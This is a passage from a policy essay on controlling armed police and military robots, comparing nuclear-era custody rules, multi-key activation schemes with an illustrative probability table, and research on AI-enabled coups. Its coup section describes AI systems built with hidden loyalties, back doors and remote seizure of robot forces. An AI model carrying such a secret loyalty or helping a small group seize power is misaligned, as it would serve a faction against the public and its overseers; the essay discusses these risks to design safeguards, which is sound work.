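A dictator could not use an atomic bomb to clear a square in his own capital, so the negotiators of 1946 never had to decide whether their rules covered policing. With robots, policing is the main issue, and governments have a long record of exempting it from such rules. A ban on possession, like the one on germ weapons, would leave no room for that exemption. But it would meet far more resistance, because robots have ordinary police uses that germ weapons lacked, such as traffic work and bomb disposal.

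Dictatorships might ignore such a rule, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives some reason to think that democracies need one too. It compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that features which assist authoritarian control are not confined to one kind. These features include gaps in oversight and the merging of administrative and military systems, and they do not require especially advanced AI. Democracies also have courts and legislatures that could enforce the rule.

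Timing also depends on who is threatened. The Soviet Union could refuse the Baruch Plan, build a bomb and negotiate later from a stronger position, but a population loses bargaining power as its government acquires robots. People could still strike, and robots that can clear a street cannot easily force anyone to do skilled work. But organising a strike is much harder if people cannot meet safely.

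### Who holds the activation keys?

Suppose a country has 10,000 armed robots and passes a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The police and the army keep the machines, but a robot's weapon works only after a civilian agency sends a code, which covers one area and expires after a day.

The commanders soon demand greater readiness. During a riot the codes take two hours to arrive, and a police officer dies. The commanders ask for codes that last a month, then for agency staff at every base, and finally for permission to act as the agency's staff themselves. The American armed forces gained custody of the nuclear stockpile through similar steps, helped by the fear of a surprise attack. Few riots endanger a country as quickly as such an attack, so the agency would have a better case for refusing, unless the same robots also guarded the border. Keeping separate forces for policing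 and border defense would help the agency preserve that case.

Next, suppose engineers build the locks into the machines. Sealed bombs made separate custody impractical in the 1950s, but digital locks let the agency control weapons it does not hold. It can also divide the key among several people. This example uses invented numbers and assumes five keyholders who decide independently. Each can be reached in an emergency 95% of the time and has a 30% chance of giving in to an improper order.

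| Keys needed | Chance that a lawful order works | Chance that an improper order works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 83% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 0.2% |

Nuclear planners face the same always/never dilemma, since their weapons must always work when authorized and never work otherwise. In domestic policing, an occasional failure to activate the robots matters less, because human police can still respond. The country can therefore require four keys, or even five, as long as it keeps enough human officers. If it has dismissed them to save money, every refusal to activate the robots leaves the streets unpoliced, and the agency will come under great pressure to leave the robots permanently active.

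Built-in locks also depend on whoever writes the software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists back doors, insiders' hidden instructions and cyberattacks among the ways to seize an automated army, and notes that a hacker could either disable the army or use it himself. A thief with the code for a nuclear weapon still has to reach the weapon, but someone with the code for networked robots might be able to control them remotely.

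Finally, the 1946 Act would not help if the president were the danger, because the president could overrule the commission. If the president also chooses the keyholders, they may all say yes, making five keys no safer than one. The law would have to give some keys to people the president cannot appoint or dismiss, such as a judge, the leader of the opposition and regional governors, and let them refuse.

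This would take real power from the president, and the opposition might withhold its key just to embarrass the government. The keyholders would also be safe only while the president had too few active robots to arrest them. The agency might have to activate no more than 200 of the 10,000 at a time, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying so many.

### Research on AI-enabled coups

Researchers have begun to propose rules for this danger. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. Leaders could openly replace staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that appeared to serve everyone. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for planning, hacking or weapons development.

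Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants developers to check AI systems for secret loyalties and make them refuse to help with coups. Buying from several suppliers is a good defence against back doors. If three companies each built a third of a robot force, a secret loyalty in one company's software would affect only a third of the machines.

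Having three separate fleets does little against a president who lawfully commands all of them. Forethought proposes limiting each person's command and making the machines obey the law. Requiring obedience to the law is a strong safeguard where judges are independent. But a ruler who controls parliament and the courts can make an order legal before giving it, and a law-abiding robot will then carry it out.

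A human soldier may refuse even a legal order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow for such disobedience, but does not answer the question. Generals would probably reject a machine that might disobey them in battle, so a willingness to refuse orders may be easier to require of police robots than of military ones.

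### The case against arguing from history

Five premises that can each hold or fail make 32 possible combinations, and the four past attempts tested at most four of them. The attempts' success rate is not much more informative. Only one of the atomic plan, the germ ban, the balloon declaration and the laser protocol clearly succeeded. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 80%.

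The historical cases are not a random sample. Writers choose cases after learning how they ended and tend to choose famous ones. They seldom study weapons that experts feared but nobody managed to build, or warnings that governments safely ignored. The choice may also depend on what the writer already fears. The Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future* (2025), introducing a talk by the political scientist Julia Morse, observes that people worried about an AI arms race borrow from nuclear institutions, while those worried about uncertainty prefer a scientific panel like the one on climate change.

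Other precedents might lead to different conclusions. RAND compares AI with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as well as nuclear technology. Encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, resembles robot software more than uranium does, because private companies develop it and anyone can copy it. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, after the technology spread anyway. Someone reasoning from that case would be much more pessimistic about controlling robots through their software than someone reasoning from blinding lasers.

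Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. In his view, nuclear history provides concepts, warns of particular mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also instructive. This is a good argument for using history to find out how a rule might go wrong. For example, demands for readiness gradually weakened civilian custody of nuclear weapons, and a drafter can check whether police commanders would have the same reasons to make such demands. But the argument doesn't justify using four cases to estimate the odds that a rule on robots would succeed.
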